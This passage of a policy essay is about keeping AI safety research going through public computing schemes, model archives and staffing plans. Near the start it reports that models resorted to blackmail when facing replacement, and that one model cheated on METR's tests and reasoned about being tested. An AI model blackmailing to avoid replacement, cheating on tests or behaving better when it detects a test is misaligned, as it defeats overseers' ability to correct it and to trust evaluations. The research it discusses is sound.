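Results can also hold across companies. Anthropic's fellows found that models from different developers sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or conflicting goals. A researcher who lost access to one company's models could have studied the same behaviour in another's.

Subliminal learning is harder to study with open-weight models, because the student picks up the teacher's preference only if both started from the same base model. The general warning that harmless-looking data can pass on a trait is useful to any developer. But researchers need the closed model itself to test whether data it generates would affect that company's next model.

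METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol gives a stronger reason for caution. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup, so anyone relying on results from earlier models would have expected less cheating. METR also saw Sol reason about the test environment. A small model that can't recognise a test can't choose to behave better during one, so experiments on it may miss that danger completely.

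Some early AI methods developed on small problems later worked on larger ones, and others did not. A network with the same basic design as LeCun's digit reader later won the ImageNet contest, but SHRDLU never worked beyond its table of blocks.

Methods and explanations developed on small models seem more likely to apply to frontier models than measurements do. An experiment on a small model may show how to detect a hidden fault, but it can't show how often a new frontier model cheats. Researchers can improve the chances that their findings will apply by testing several sizes of the same open-weight model. If a behaviour appears in 1 per cent of runs on the smallest, 2 per cent on the next and 4 per cent on the largest, they can predict a higher rate in a frontier model and then pay for one test to check. In the cost example, one frontier test costs as much as 33 tests on the open-weight model,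 excluding setup time.

### Public computing schemes

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computers, data and models. According to the NSF, the science agency that runs it, NAIRR started as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported more than 800 projects with help from over 25 private partners. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the agency is now making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure, GovExec (2026) reports. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) reports an award of $35 million over five years for a new operations centre in San Diego.

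That money pays for coordination, support and training more than for processors. Even if all $7 million a year went on H100s at the median price, it would rent only about 240 of them full-time. Much of the rest depends on other federal bodies and on companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, which might contribute less in a slump. The scheme is also legally weak, because no law requires it and an agency can close such a programme more easily. MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it in law.

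Britain and Europe have put more emphasis on buying machines. Isambard-AI, which opened fully in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia processors, and JUPITER, in Germany, has roughly 24,000. One per cent of Isambard-AI's capacity would be enough for about 350 experiments a year, each using eight processors for a week. A government that already owns a computer still has to pay for electricity and staff, but it doesn't need a company's goodwill to keep it running.

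Governments can still cancel a planned supercomputer before they buy it. In August 2024 a new British government dropped plans for an £800 million machine at Edinburgh, where AI researchers had once struggled to get a DEC-10. Ministers revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. A safety group that had planned its research around the machine would have had to work on something else in the meantime.

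Public computers work well for experiments on open-weight models but are much less useful for evaluating frontier models, because developers are unlikely to put their most valuable weights on a shared university machine. Safety researchers also compete for time on these machines with scientists working on medicines, materials and the climate. In a slump, reserving a small share of that time for safety would help them more than a general promise of access.

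### What groups could prepare now

Saving open-weight models is cheap. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes and one with a trillion takes up two terabytes, so either would fit on an ordinary disk. An archive should also keep the software needed to run each model and, where developers publish them, versions from different stages of training.

Closed models are harder to preserve. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent researchers need stable access to a model even after newer versions replace it, or they can't repeat earlier tests. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This helps, but it doesn't give outsiders access to the weights, and the promise doesn't cover what happens to them if the company fails. Researchers can at least save every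 prompt and answer and record which version of the model produced them, so that others can reanalyse the results.

Testing tools should work with as many models as possible. A group that writes its tests for one company's interface may have to rewrite them if it loses access, but could switch within days if its tools also ran on open-weight models. Access agreements could also help by requiring companies to give several months' notice before ending access and to let testers finish and publish work they had already started. Testers are more likely to get such terms now, while companies want independent evaluators to vouch for them.

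Groups that depend on frontier models could also keep part of their work cheap. A ten-person group might have three people on theory or governance, three on open-weight models and four on frontier evaluation. If it lost all its privileged access, six people could carry on, and the other four could move to open-weight models using tools they already knew. The drawback is that in good years the group would do less of the frontier testing that nobody else can do.
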